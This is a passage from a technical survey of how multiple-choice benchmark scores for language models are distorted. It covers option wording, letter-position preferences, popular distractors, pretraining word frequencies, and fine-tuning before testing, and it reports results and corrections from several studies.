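If competition had caused many of the errors, accuracy should have risen too, but in several models it did not. Across different prompts for MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions on 57 subjects, the rank correlation between accuracy and the probability on the listed options was 1.00 for FLAN-T5 and 0.98 for text-davinci-003, both of which were trained beyond next-word prediction. For two base models, GPT-3 curie and OPT 30B, it was −0.84. These base models were most accurate when the prompt contained only the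 question, perhaps because that looks most like ordinary text.

Showing the options and asking the question also have different effects. On MMLU, without worked examples, adding the options to an otherwise empty prompt raised the average probability on them from 0% to 67%, but accuracy stayed near chance. Adding the question raised that probability by another 3 points and accuracy by about 12. So a model can learn from the prompt which strings are acceptable without becoming more likely to choose the right one.

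PMI scoring always raised accuracy when the prompt left out the options, and it generally lowered accuracy for the strongest models. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore recommend PMI with no options in the prompt for base models, and lettered options without such a correction for instruction-tuned models. They also point out that PMI is biased against options that would be good answers to many questions. Such an option has a high probability before the question appears, so PMI lowers its score even when it is right.

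### Giving each option several wordings

A more direct remedy for unfamiliar wording is to try other wordings. Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, call their version ParaEval. Claude Opus 4.6 writes five paraphrases of every option, right and wrong, and each option gets the score of its most probable wording:

option score = the highest value of log P(wording | question) among the option's wordings

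To test this, Janeiro and colleagues needed models that had learned the same facts from different wording. They trained English and Spanish models on the same corpus, using the original text for one and a machine translation for the other. They also trained a second English model on text translated into Spanish and back. If both models in a pair learned the same facts, a difference in their scores comes from the test.

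| Pair of models | Benchmark | Standard scores | Gap | ParaEval scores | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English and Spanish, 1 billion parameters | ARC-Easy | 72.3% and 70.0% | 2.3 | 70.5% and 70.2% | 0.3 |
| English and Spanish, 3 billion parameters | MMLU | 37.3% and 33.5% | 3.8 | 38.3% and 37.8% | 0.5 |
| English and back-translated English, 1 billion parameters | HellaSwag | 44.5% and 40.1% | 4.4 | 41.5% and 42.7% | −1.3 |

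ParaEval doesn't seem to shrink these gaps just by being bad at telling models apart, since it still separates the English models by size on ARC-Easy, where those with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters score 70.5%, 78.9% and 83.2%. The right gap may not be exactly zero, though. AI judges gave the translations an average of 4.5 out of 5 for preserving meaning, so some facts may have been lost in translation into Spanish.

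PMI scoring narrowed the gap much less. In an earlier test on ARC-Easy, with English prompt templates for both models, the gap was 5.3 points with raw scores and 4.4 with PMI. Normalising by tokens widened it to 8.0.

The result also depends on taking the maximum over the wordings. Averaging over them instead left a gap of 4.8 points on ARC-Easy for the smallest models, presumably because a few awkward paraphrases pull the average down. Adding up the wordings' probabilities, which is closer to the original idea of surface form competition, left a gap of 0.6 points. Passing under the maximum shows only that a model ranks the right idea highest when every idea appears in its best wording. The model might still fail to recognise the same fact in a textbook's phrasing.

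When Janeiro and colleagues gave only the right answers their best wording, accuracy rose by about 8 points for the smallest English model and 14 for the larger ones. They conclude that many apparent errors are mismatches of phrasing, but accuracy could not have fallen in this test, because taking the best of several wordings can only raise the right option's score. When they did the same for the wrong options alone, accuracy dropped by 12 or 13 points. The fair comparison gives every option its paraphrases. In that comparison, the smallest English model's answers changed from wrong to right on 102 ARC-Easy questions and from right to wrong on 149. Apparently, the model had earlier got some questions right because the wrong options were clumsily worded.

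ParaEval also treats right and wrong options slightly differently. Claude first answers each question in its own words, and that answer joins the list of wordings only if it is correct, so the right option may get a natural phrasing that the wrong ones lack. This should matter little when comparing two models, but it could raise both scores. ParaEval also doesn't correct for how common an idea is in text across all its wordings, so the best wording of a common idea will still have an advantage over the best wording of a rare one.

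### Choosing a set-up for base models

The same questions can be scored in many ways, and an examiner's choice of method could determine the conclusion. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) compares six Norwegian base models that differ only in their training text. One set-up scored by text and counted right answers, while the other scored by letter and averaged the probability of the right answer. The set-ups also combined the tasks differently. The model trained on a corpus called MADLAD-400 came first under one set-up and last under the other. The rank correlation between the two orders (Kendall's τ) was −0.6, which for six models without ties means that the two orders reversed 12 of the 15 possible pairs. Because the set-ups differ in several ways at once, we can't tell from this example which difference changed the ranking.

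Qian and colleagues compared evaluation set-ups on 26 small models and 80 tasks in four languages. They looked for scores that rise steadily during training, stand clearly above chance, and rank the models in a stable order from one saved copy to the next. Using several prompts and five worked examples helped throughout. For small models, scoring by text and using the probability of the right answer worked best. Scoring by letter and counting right answers became more competitive as models grew. This makes sense, because a model's choice of letter is informative only if the model understands the multiple-choice format.

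These criteria are good for discarding noisy set-ups, but they don't test whether a score reflects competence. A model also gets steadily better during training at telling likely strings from unlikely ones. On a benchmark like ARC-Easy, where likely strings tend to be the right answers, a score could rise smoothly for that reason and meet all three criteria.

### Preferences for particular letters

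Scoring by letter makes every answer equally short, but models don't assign the letters equal probability. Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *The Base-Rate Effect on LLM Benchmark Performance*, measured this option prior using a prompt with no question and the word "choice" in place of every option, and averaged the results over all 24 orders of the labels. All five models they tested favoured A.

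On an ordinary test, this preference can hide inside a normal-looking score. A program that always answers A gets about 25% on a four-option test, the same as one that guesses at random. Moore and colleagues therefore built a variant of MMLU called Nvr-X-MMLU, as follows:

1. Choose a letter X to exclude.
2. For each question, shuffle the options until the right answer is at some letter other than X.
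3. Measure the model's accuracy on all the questions.
4. Repeat for each of the four letters, and take the lowest of the four accuracies as the score.

A program that always answers A now scores 0%, because it gets every question wrong when A is never the right answer. A program that never answers A but guesses evenly among B, C and D scores about 22%. For instance, when B is never the right answer, the right answer is equally likely to be A, C or D. The program always misses it at A and picks it a third of the time at C or D, so it scores 2/3 × 1/3, or about 22%.

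| Model | Ordinary MMLU | A never right | B never right | C never right | D never right | Mean of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 23.1% | 0.7% | 33.6% | 33.3% | 32.4% | 25.0% |
| Mistral | 39.3% | 27.3% | 44.5% | 46.8% | 51.2% | 42.5% |
| Llama 3 | 57.4% | 56.0% | 58.6% | 57.1% | 62.9% | 58.7% |

GPT-2 answered A almost every time. Its 23.1% on ordinary MMLU matches the average share of questions whose right answer is A, so the score doesn't measure what the model knows. Mistral's score dropped to 27.3% in the version where A is never right. That is close to the 25% expected from guessing, but it doesn't show that Mistral was hardly better than a guesser. If Mistral answers A when it is unsure, it gets all of those questions wrong, whereas a random guesser would still get a quarter of them right.

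Moore and colleagues use the minimum as the score, which describes the worst case. The last column gives the mean, calculated from their figures, which is a better estimate of accuracy when the right answer is equally likely to be at any letter. GPT-2's mean is exactly 25%. An examiner should report both scores, since the gap between them shows how much accuracy depends on the letter of the right answer. The study covers only small models without worked examples in the prompt, so these results are weak evidence about larger models.

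#### When the measured preference has the wrong sign

Moore and colleagues also tried to avoid letter preferences by asking about each letter separately. They used a phrase such as "answer choice A is the" for each letter and compared the probability of the word "best" after each one. This weakened the link between letter preferences and accuracy in most models but did not remove it. Mistral scored only 10.7% when the correct answer was never A.

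*Reasoning Beyond Bias* (Moore, Roberts and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up with Llama 3.1 8B, again measured the option prior without a question and found that A was highest and C lowest. Yet on real questions, asked one letter at a time, the model chose C most often. When it could first write up to 100 tokens of reasoning, the pattern became more extreme, and it never chose D. Having it reason about each option separately brought its choices much closer to the true distribution of answers.

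Correcting scores with an estimated prior can make a bias worse. Dividing by the preferences from the question-free prompt would have boosted C further, although the model already chose it too often. Estimating priors from random strings carries the same risk. The prompt used for the estimate has to match the format of the real test, and the examiner should check that the estimate predicts which answers the model actually favors before dividing by it.

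### How often answers change, and where they go

Many studies summarise letter bias in one number, the standard deviation of the share of answers that each letter receives. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) proves that this number is the product of two quantities with different meanings.

Their example is a science question about which type of energy a radiator gives off. Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, correctly answered A when "heat" was at A. When the options moved round by one place, it answered A again, which now meant "electrical". Over two more moves it also chose "solar" and "light". If tested only in the original order, it would have got full marks.

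The proof needs a *balanced* set of orderings, in which every option appears equally often at every letter. For four options, moving them round one place at a time gives four such orderings. Call a question *stable* if the model picks the same option, by its text, in all four, and say that it *flips* otherwise. The *flip rate* F is the share of questions that flip. The argument then goes as follows:

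1. In a stable question, the chosen option visits every letter once, so each letter gets exactly 1/4 of the answers.
2. Let g be a letter's share of the answers to the questions that flip. Its share f of all answers is then f = (1 − F) × 1/4 + F × g.
3. Subtracting 1/4 from both sides gives f − 1/4 = F × (g − 1/4).
4. Every letter's distance from an even share is therefore F times what it is among the flipping questions, and the standard deviation shrinks by the same factor.

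Ok and colleagues call the standard deviation of g the *positional skew*, so the result is:

pooled bias = flip rate × positional skew

Suppose a model flips on 20% of questions, and its answers to those go to A, B, C and D in shares of 0.55, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.15. The distances from an even share are 0.30, −0.10, −0.10 and −0.10:

positional skew = √[(0.30² + 3 × 0.10²) / 4] = √0.03 = 0.173

pooled bias = 0.2 × 0.173 = 0.035

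Over all questions, this model answers A 31% of the time and each other letter 23% of the time. A second model could flip on 60% of questions but spread those answers more evenly, with a share of 0.35 for A and about 0.217 for each other letter. Its skew on those questions would be 0.058, and 0.6 × 0.058 is again 0.035. Its overall shares would also be 31% and 23%. The pooled number is therefore the same for both models, although the second model's answer depends on the order of the options for three times as many questions.

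The identity is arithmetic and doesn't explain why a model flips. To find out why, Ok and colleagues compared 41 open models on 12 benchmarks. The flip rate had a rank correlation of −0.95 with accuracy, and flips were most common where the model's two leading options were close in probability. The skew had a correlation of only −0.33 with accuracy, and the flipping answers leaned towards the letters that the model's option prior favoured. So a high flip rate mostly indicates uncertainty, and the skew is the better measure of the option prior.

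#### What each correction changes

*Prior correction* divides each letter's probability by the model's prior, which is its general preference for that letter. One version, PriDe, estimates the prior from a few questions asked with their options in several orders. In the radiator example, Phi-3-mini gave "heat" 0.44 when it was at B and gave "electrical", at A, 0.56. Suppose its prior for A is 1.5 times its prior for any other letter. Dividing 0.56 by 1.5 gives 0.37, so "heat" now has the higher score. But when "heat" was at D, it had 0.32 and "light", at A, had 0.68. Dividing 0.68 by 1.5 gives 0.45, which is still higher than 0.32. The model's answer would therefore still change with the order of the options, though it would choose A less often.

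*Reversal* means asking the model each question again with the options in the opposite order, then multiplying the two probabilities each option receives. An option at A in one order is at D in the other, so its product reflects the model's preferences for both letters. This cancels a preference that declines steadily from A to D, but not a preference for A alone, which still gives the two outer options an advantage over the two inner ones.

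These are the average effects on benchmarks with at least three options. The percentages come from average changes in the logarithms. "Spread by letter" is how much accuracy drops when all the right answers move from the model's best letter to its worst.

| Correction | Flip rate | Positional skew | Spread by letter | Accuracy | Questions with the same wrong answer in every order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
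| None | – | – | 16.7 points | – | – |
| Prior correction (PriDe) | No change | 32% lower | 9.6 points | +0.5 points | +0.3 points |
| Reversal | 42% lower | 24% lower | 8.2 points | +2.8 points | +6.2 points |
| PriDe, then reversal | 42% lower | 37% lower | 5.3 points | +2.9 points | +6.6 points |

Prior correction mainly reduces the skew, while reversal mainly reduces the flip rate, though the two look about the same if only the spread by letter is measured. The difference matters when comparing models. Without correction, about 15% of pairs of models swapped places depending on the order of the options. Prior correction with PriDe left that figure unchanged, and reversal reduced it to about 11%.

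Reversal made many answers stable, but the share of questions with a stable wrong answer (last column) rose more than accuracy did. This is a reason not to treat consistency as a sign of competence, so an examiner should report accuracy next to the flip rate and the skew.

Letter preferences may matter much less for the newest models. Ok and colleagues put 535 MMLU questions to three recent closed models, GPT-6.1-Sol, GPT-6-Luna and GPT-5.6-Terra, and detected no preference for any answer position, although their test was conservative and could miss a small one. GPT-5.6-Terra changed its answer to 6.7% of questions when the options were reordered and to 6.2% when the same prompt was repeated. Only GPT-6-Luna changed clearly more often after reordering, at 21.0% against 16.8% for repeats. When a model samples its answers, the share that changes after reordering means little unless it is compared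 with the share that changes on a repeat.

### Famous names among the wrong options

Rewording or reordering the options doesn't help if a model favors famous names. Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) built the PopMCQ benchmark to measure this preference in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*. They took questions about people, places and other entities, had GPT-4o write 20 wrong answers for each, and used Wikipedia page views to measure popularity. Page views only approximate how often a name appeared in a model's training data, which researchers can sometimes count directly.

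Each question appears with several sets of wrong options. In the *baseline* condition, the wrong options are chosen at random. In the *trap* condition, they are the three most popular candidates, and all three must be more popular than the right answer. In the *reverse* condition, they are all less popular than the right answer.

Abdallah and colleagues report three main signs of bias in the trap condition. Correctness correlated negatively with the popularity of the chosen option, with an average correlation of −0.86 over 22 models on one set of questions. When models missed questions that they had answered correctly without options, they chose an option more popular than the right one 99.8% of the time. One model, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, chose from the more popular half of the options 66% of the time.

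The first two results largely follow from the design. Every wrong option in the trap condition is more popular than the right answer, so every error must go to a more popular option, and the figure should be 100% even for a program that picks at random. The correlation has the same problem. Suppose the right answer always has a popularity of 0.1 and the wrong ones have 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. A random guesser would show a rank correlation of −0.77. A model that was right 45% of the time and spread its errors evenly, with no preference for popular options, would show −0.91. The correlation turns positive in the reverse condition because the right answer is then always the most popular.

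The 66% figure is only slightly more informative. DeepSeek-V2-Lite was wrong on 68.9% of these questions. If it had spread its errors evenly over the three wrong options, about 46% of its answers would have come from the more popular half, so 66% suggests that it preferred the most famous names. However, about 95% of errors also fall in the popular half for Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Phi-4, although their accuracies range from 34% to 53%. Such uniform results may mean that very famous names often tie for popularity and all count as part of the top half.

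Accuracy is a better guide, because nothing in the design forces it to fall. The questions and right answers stay the same, and only the wrong options change:

| Model | Baseline | Trap | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 44.9% | 45.5% | 44.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 29.3% | 33.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.1% | 58.7% | 67.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.8% | 55.4% | 64.6% |

Llama-3-8B did no worse with famous wrong options, and Gemma-2-9B did better. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that a world-famous name unrelated to the question can be easier to rule out than an obscure but plausible one. The stronger models lost accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell by 6.4 points, or about 56 of the 874 questions. That drop is nearly three standard errors, even without accounting for the pairing of the questions. The reasoning model o1-mini fell by 5.6 points, from 70.1% to 64.5%.

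So there is reasonable evidence that famous wrong answers lower the scores of some capable models by a few points, far less than the correlations suggest. Even this drop might not be due to fame alone, since the most popular wrong answers could also be more plausible. Abdallah and colleagues found only a weak relation between popularity and GPT-4o's ratings of plausibility, with rank correlations below 0.24, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

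The paper also argues that the errors are not simply gaps in knowledge. On the questions that five models had answered correctly without options, the models together scored only 52% in the trap condition. That is surprisingly low, but multiple-choice scoring could lower accuracy for other reasons, including letter preferences. Attributing the loss to popularity would require knowing the models' accuracy on those same questions with the baseline options. The paper also cites the fact that 29% of errors in the trap condition were on questions that the same model got right in the reverse condition, but random guessing in both conditions would produce 25%.

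#### Correcting for popularity

Abdallah and colleagues propose a correction, PopDebias, that lowers an option's probability according to its popularity. In the trap condition it raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 42.0% to 76.1%. This is weak evidence that Qwen2.5-7B knew the extra answers, because the right answer in that condition is always the least popular option. A program that never read the question could score 100% by picking the option with the fewest page views, and any correction that penalises popularity adds some of that information from outside the model. In the reverse condition, where favouring the least popular option would mislead, the average gain across eight models was 2.2 points.

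PriDe, by comparison, changed the accuracy of four models by no more than 1.5 points in the trap condition, which is expected because it corrects only for letters.

A fairer test would balance the popularity of the right answers, just as balanced orderings balance their letters. The right answer would be the most popular option in a quarter of the questions, the second most popular in another quarter, and so on. A random guesser would then show no correlation between popularity and being right, and always choosing the least popular option would earn 25%. If a model was still more accurate when the right answer was famous, the examiner could use that difference to estimate the effect of popularity. Correcting for popularity could then raise the overall score only by making better use of what the model knew.

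## Tracing a gap to the training data, by counting and by retraining

If a developer has published the pretraining corpus, researchers can count names or numbers in it directly, rather than use a substitute such as Wikipedia page views, and check whether accuracy rises with the counts. They can also change the text, train a new model on it and see whether the gap changes. Retraining gives much better evidence of a cause, but it takes a lot of compute, so most of this work uses small models.

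### Counting numbers in a public corpus

Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, tested GPT-J-6B, a model with 6 billion parameters that was trained on the Pile. A typical item asked for 24 times 18, after a few worked examples. For each first number, they counted its occurrences in the Pile and averaged the model's accuracy over second numbers from 1 to 50. Their *performance gap* is a probability gap based on these counts:

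performance gap = accuracy on the most frequent tenth of terms − accuracy on the least frequent tenth

There were about 100 first numbers, so each tenth contained about ten of them. For conversions between units of time, they counted how often the number occurred within five words of the unit.

| Task | Worked examples in prompt | Accuracy | Performance gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 2 | 35.9% | 77.6 points |
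| Addition | 2 | 88.2% | 16.8 points |
| Years to months | 8 | 45.4% | 55.0 points |
| Decades to years | 8 | 99.6% | 0 points |

GPT-J is now only of historical interest, but its multiplication gap is still striking. It must have scored at least 77.6% with the most frequent numbers and at most 22.4% with the least frequent. Even the rarer numbers occur millions of times in the Pile, the model's training text.

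But frequent numbers may also be easier to multiply. People write small and round numbers most often, and 3 × 17 is easier than 87 × 17. Item difficulty could therefore explain much of the gap. Comparing numbers of similar size is fairer. GPT-J was over 20 points more accurate with 24 than with 23, but that is only one pair. A fuller test would compare many common numbers with their neighbours, as McCoy and colleagues did for counting. A regression on item results can also adjust for size and other properties, but only those the examiner has measured.

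The result also depends on what researchers count. When Razeghi and colleagues counted how often the first number and the correct product occurred within five words of each other, the multiplication gap rose to 89.9 points. Such pairs are more likely to come from multiplications, so the larger gap fits the idea that GPT-J had memorised some products. However, small numbers appear near each other for many other reasons.

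Converting decades to years only requires adding a zero to the end. With eight worked examples, accuracy was 99.6%, which left almost no room for a gap. With two, accuracy was 76.5% and the gap was 38.8 points. In a harder version of the multiplication task, the symbol # replaced the word "times", and the model had to infer the operation from the examples. As the number of examples rose from 2 to 16, the gap grew from 14.1 to 39.6 points. Razeghi and colleagues suggest that growing gaps may mean the model is using patterns from pretraining. But accuracy also rose, from 3.1% to 11.0%, which left more room for a gap.

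Razeghi and colleagues say that they are not making a causal claim, and they recommend experiments that intervene in training.

### Changing the training text of small models

Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, carried out such an experiment. Their models had to complete sentences such as "By total area, among the two countries France and Brazil, the larger country is". The corpus mentions France 211.5 million times and Brazil 67.3 million times, but Brazil is about 15 times larger. Putting each question in both orders separates three ways of answering:

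| What determines the answer | France named first | Brazil named first |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency in the corpus | France | France |
| Position, if the model favours the first name | France | Brazil |
| True area | Brazil | Brazil |

Chan and colleagues saved copies of each model throughout training, called *checkpoints*, and fitted a logistic regression to the answers at every one:

log-odds of choosing the first name = a + b × log(count₁ / count₂) + c × log(value₁ / value₂)

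The counts cover the text used in training up to that checkpoint, and the values here are areas. With France first, the two base-ten logarithms are 0.50 for frequency and −1.19 for area. With Brazil first, both change sign but *a* stays the same, so *a* captures the preference for a position. The importance of each term is measured by how many points of accuracy the regression loses in predicting the model's answers when that term is removed.

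The models had 163 million parameters and trained on about a billion tokens, most of them natural text from the corpus of OLMo-2, an open model family. Models this small do not learn to compare areas from natural text alone. Chan and colleagues therefore added correct comparisons, in the exact wording of the test, and varied their share of the tokens:

| Share of task sentences | Frequency | Position | True area |
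|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Early, fading by step 1,000 | Lasts to the end | Never learned |
| 0.01% | Early, fading by step 1,000 | Lasts to the end | Never learned |
| 0.1% | Early, fading by step 1,000 | Brief | From about step 2,500 |
| 1% | Early, fading by step 1,000 | Absent | Within 1,000 steps |

The models differed only in the amount of task data, so that amount must have determined whether they learned the comparison. It had no visible effect on their early preference for frequent names.

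To test that preference, Chan and colleagues changed how often each country appeared. In natural text, a few countries get most of the mentions, and the most common one in this sample appeared 6,800 times as often as the rarest. They selected other text and task sentences in which all countries were about equally common, which reduced the ratio to 11. With 0.1% of task sentences, the early frequency phase nearly disappeared, and area began to predict the answers sooner and more strongly. Balancing only the natural text also weakened the phase considerably, but balancing only the task sentences left it strong. For people's birth years, the task sentences mattered more, possibly because natural text mentions most people so rarely.

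The frequency phase is weaker partly by definition, because a model can't favour the more frequent country when all are about equally frequent. The earlier learning of area is more informative, but the measure may exaggerate the improvement. In natural text, frequency and area are correlated (0.62 on logarithmic scales), so if the area term is removed, the frequency term can partly replace it, which makes area look less important than it is. This can't happen once the counts are even. Plain accuracy would be a better measure for this comparison. Chan and colleagues also acknowledge that evening out the countries changes the topics of the text, for example by replacing articles on American politics with articles on fruit in Madagascar.

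A model might have memorised the comparisons in the task sentences. One test of this withheld 4,644 of the 23,220 country pairs from a model trained with 1% task sentences. By late training, area predicted the model's answers about as well on the withheld pairs as on the others, so it had not just memorised pairs. But each country still appeared in about 170 other comparisons, and the model could have learned a ranking from these without retrieving any areas. A ranking is enough to answer the task questions, though not to work out how much larger one country is than another.

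Some of the early bias also remained late in training on natural frequencies. Accuracy was still higher when the right answer was the more frequent country.

### The same phases in models of up to 32 billion parameters

OLMo-2's developers published its checkpoints and corpus, so Chan and colleagues could repeat the analysis on models with 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, trained without added task sentences. On country area, all four models relied first on frequency and then on position. Only the two largest later used area, after about 1 trillion tokens for the 13-billion-parameter model and 400 billion for the 32-billion-parameter model.

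Accuracy can be misleading on this task. The smallest model got 66.7% of area questions right after 5 billion tokens of training, but only 60.9% at the end, after 4 trillion. True area contributed almost nothing to predicting its answers at any point. Its early advantage over guessing presumably came mostly from choosing frequently mentioned countries, which tend to be larger.

Chan and colleagues then gave the largest model nine kinds of comparison, each in two directions, such as asking for the larger or the smaller country. At the first public checkpoint, name frequency was the strongest predictor of the model's answers in 15 of the 18 versions. Partial knowledge is unlikely to explain this, because eight of the 15 asked for the smaller or earlier item, where the more frequent name is usually wrong. They also reran the smallest model's first 1,000 training steps, and frequency was the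 strongest predictor throughout for seven of the nine comparisons.

Later in training, the results depended much more on the task. Country area went through all three phases, but other comparisons skipped some, and on a few even the largest model had trouble learning the right method. When two phases did appear, they mostly came in the same order. These are the largest model's answers at selected checkpoints, as percentages of pairs asked in both orders:

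| Comparison | Tokens so far | Chose the first name both times | Chose the second name both times | Right both times | Wrong both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's birth years | 84 billion | 0.1% | 72.5% | 19.5% | 7.9% |
| Universities' founding years | 1 trillion | 0.9% | 34.1% | 34.6% | 30.4% |
| Universities' student numbers | 5 trillion | 37.2% | 0.3% | 53.2% | 9.3% |
| Countries' areas | 5 trillion | 8.2% | 4.6% | 78.1% | 9.1% |

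On the student-number questions, the model answered correctly in both orders for only 53% of pairs. Its ordinary accuracy would be about 72%, because that score includes credit for always choosing the name listed first, which is right in one of the two orders. Someone testing a model they cannot retrain can still ask each comparison in both orders and, if the training corpus is public, check whether the errors favour frequent names.

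Chan and colleagues did not alter the training text of the larger models, and concede that they have no causal evidence at that scale. The similar order of phases makes the same cause plausible.

### How much of word prediction simple statistics explain

Comparing countries is a narrow task. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) looks more broadly at the probabilities that models assign to words in ordinary sentences. It analyses over 1,400 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, using sentences that did not occur in the models' training text.

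A regression used three measures to predict the log probability each model assigned to a word: the word's frequency in a corpus, its *5-gram probability* (an estimate of how often it follows the four words before it), and how close its meaning is to that of the preceding words. Together these explained up to 98% of the variance early in training, when frequency had the most influence. The share then fell as 5-grams became more important, but it stayed at or above half for every model after the earliest steps. It fell furthest in the largest models, which also began to do better on standard benchmarks at this stage. Even then, word frequency helped to predict the models' probabilities after the regression had accounted for 5-grams.

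Much of the variance comes from differences like the one between "the" and "jungle", which any good predictor of text would also reproduce. A benchmark score depends on much finer distinctions. "France" and "Brazil" are both common words that fit the sentence about area, so a regression could predict both probabilities fairly well and still be wrong about which is higher. We therefore can't conclude that simple statistics explain half of a benchmark score.

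### Choosing training text that resembles the benchmark

Word frequencies in the corpus can nevertheless affect benchmark scores. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, measured how well a corpus matches a benchmark by *unigram cross-entropy*:

cross-entropy = −Σ (word's share of the benchmark) × log₂(word's share of the corpus)

For example, suppose a benchmark consisted only of "heat" and "ice", in equal numbers. If "heat" made up 1/1,024 of a corpus and "ice" made up 1/4,096, the cross-entropy would be (10 + 12) / 2 = 11 bits. In a corpus where both words were half as common, it would be 12 bits, which is a worse match.

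Kim and colleagues trained models of up to 3.4 billion parameters on different corpora, and those trained on a corpus that better matched the benchmarks scored higher. Since corpora also differ in quality and subject matter, they repeated the comparison within a single corpus. They kept the 20% of its documents that best matched seven benchmarks, trained new models on 70 billion tokens from that selection, and compared them with models trained on the same number of tokens from a random selection.

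With the FineWeb-Edu corpus and a 1.3-billion-parameter model, the selection raised the average score on the seven target benchmarks from 59.1% to 61.9%. The average on four other benchmarks rose from 42.6% to 43.4%, which is less than the variation between training runs. With another corpus, DCLM, the gain on the targets was 4.1 points. Kim and colleagues then removed documents that shared 13-word strings with the benchmarks and retrained. The gain was still 3.4 points, so copied test items explain little of it. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports a similar pattern for another selection method, which raised scores on a chosen benchmark but often lowered them on others.

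These experiments show that the choice of training text caused the gains, but the models may have gained more than familiarity with wording. Documents that share the vocabulary of a science test are often about science, so a model trained on them may also know more science. The measure also does not correctly rank corpora by how well the resulting models do on tests of grammar or arithmetic, where word frequencies leave out most of what matters.

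### Fine-tuning every model on the same task

Few examiners can retrain models from scratch, but many can train existing open models further, which is called *fine-tuning*. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task*, use fine-tuning to correct for differences in how much relevant training models have already had. Their title refers to using knowledge about a test to choose training data, for example by including many multiple-choice questions. They regard this as legitimate, or at least unavoidable, unlike training on the test items themselves.

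They tested 56 base models on MMLU and GSM8K and fitted this equation:

accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N

Here r is the accuracy expected from guessing, C is the computation used in pretraining, and c is where scores begin to rise above chance. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal computation. This lead was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

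Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on the same data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, whose remaining lead was small and not statistically significant.

Two further experiments support the explanation that newer models had simply had more practice:

1. They fine-tuned copies of the older models and compared them with the untouched originals. The copies led by slightly more than the newer models had. When both groups received further fine-tuning, the lead disappeared.
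2. They took two benchmarks, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, on which newer models had no apparent advantage when scored by the text of the options. When the same questions appeared with lettered options, the newer models pulled ahead. Memory of the questions should have helped in both formats, so practice with lettered options is a better explanation.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, recommend fine-tuning before testing as a default, because benchmarks for similar skills otherwise often rank models differently. This suits a comparison of pretraining methods, where unequal practice would distort the result. It is less suitable for deciding whether a released model can do school mathematics, because fine-tuning on 600,000 problems may teach an older model mathematics that it did not know. Equal scores afterwards would show that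 both models could learn the task, even if only one could do it before.

The choice of practice material also affects the result. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned a small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of several datasets. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, varied by over 16 points depending on the dataset. They propose a method that needs only one labelled example. After reinforcement learning on that example, the model answers the benchmark's own questions many times and gets a reward for agreeing with its most common answer, without ever receiving the correct answers. Changing the initial example moved the MATH500 score by less than 1 point, and models did about as well on questions held out from this training.

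Developers had reported scores for fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that averaged 27 points above the base model's. After Wang and Heckel gave the base model and the fine-tuned versions the same treatment, most of the difference disappeared, although DeepSeek-R1-Distill kept a lead. They conclude that many reported gains in reasoning come from familiarity with the task. The treatment supports this conclusion because it rewards a model for its own majority answer, which can't easily add new knowledge. But it is also reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, much like the training that some of the fine-tuned versions had received, so the base model may instead have caught up because it went through a short version of the same training.

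### When practice teaches surface cues

Fine-tuning does not help if the training examples contain shortcuts that also work on the test. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) found such shortcuts in CLadder, a program that generates yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. CLadder appears safe from memorisation because it can always produce new questions.

Suppose a question states that 40% of patients recover without a drug and 60% with it, and asks whether the drug would increase recovery. Those two figures are generally not enough to answer it, since healthier patients may have been more likely to take the drug. A sound method also needs the *causal graph*, a description of what influences what. But for many CLadder questions of this type, you can nearly always get the right answer by comparing the first two percentages and checking whether the question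 contains "increase" or "decrease".

Clarke and colleagues trained a *random forest*, which combines the votes of many simple decision trees, on features such as the question's length, its first, second and last percentages, and whether it contains certain phrases. It averaged 87% on CLadder. It scored 100% on questions about collider bias, a type of misleading correlation, because the wording alone determines the answer.

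They also fine-tuned four open language models that had probably not been trained on CLadder. Their initial scores ranged from 52% to 64%. All four exceeded 80% after 2,000 examples and 94% after 16,000, although the largest had about ten times as many parameters as the smallest. Their nearly equal scores after fine-tuning are not good evidence of equal causal reasoning, since much simpler rules are enough to answer most of the questions correctly.

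Frontier models may also depend on cues. When Clarke and colleagues deleted the background conditions, the causal graph or both, five of these models lost only 0.6 to 4.2 points. When they deleted percentages needed to calculate the answer, accuracy stayed 11 to 21 points above the 50% they expected from guessing. Some of that margin is legitimate, because the answers to collider-bias questions never depend on the numbers. But those questions make up only about 4% of the set, so answering them all correctly would add only about 2 points.

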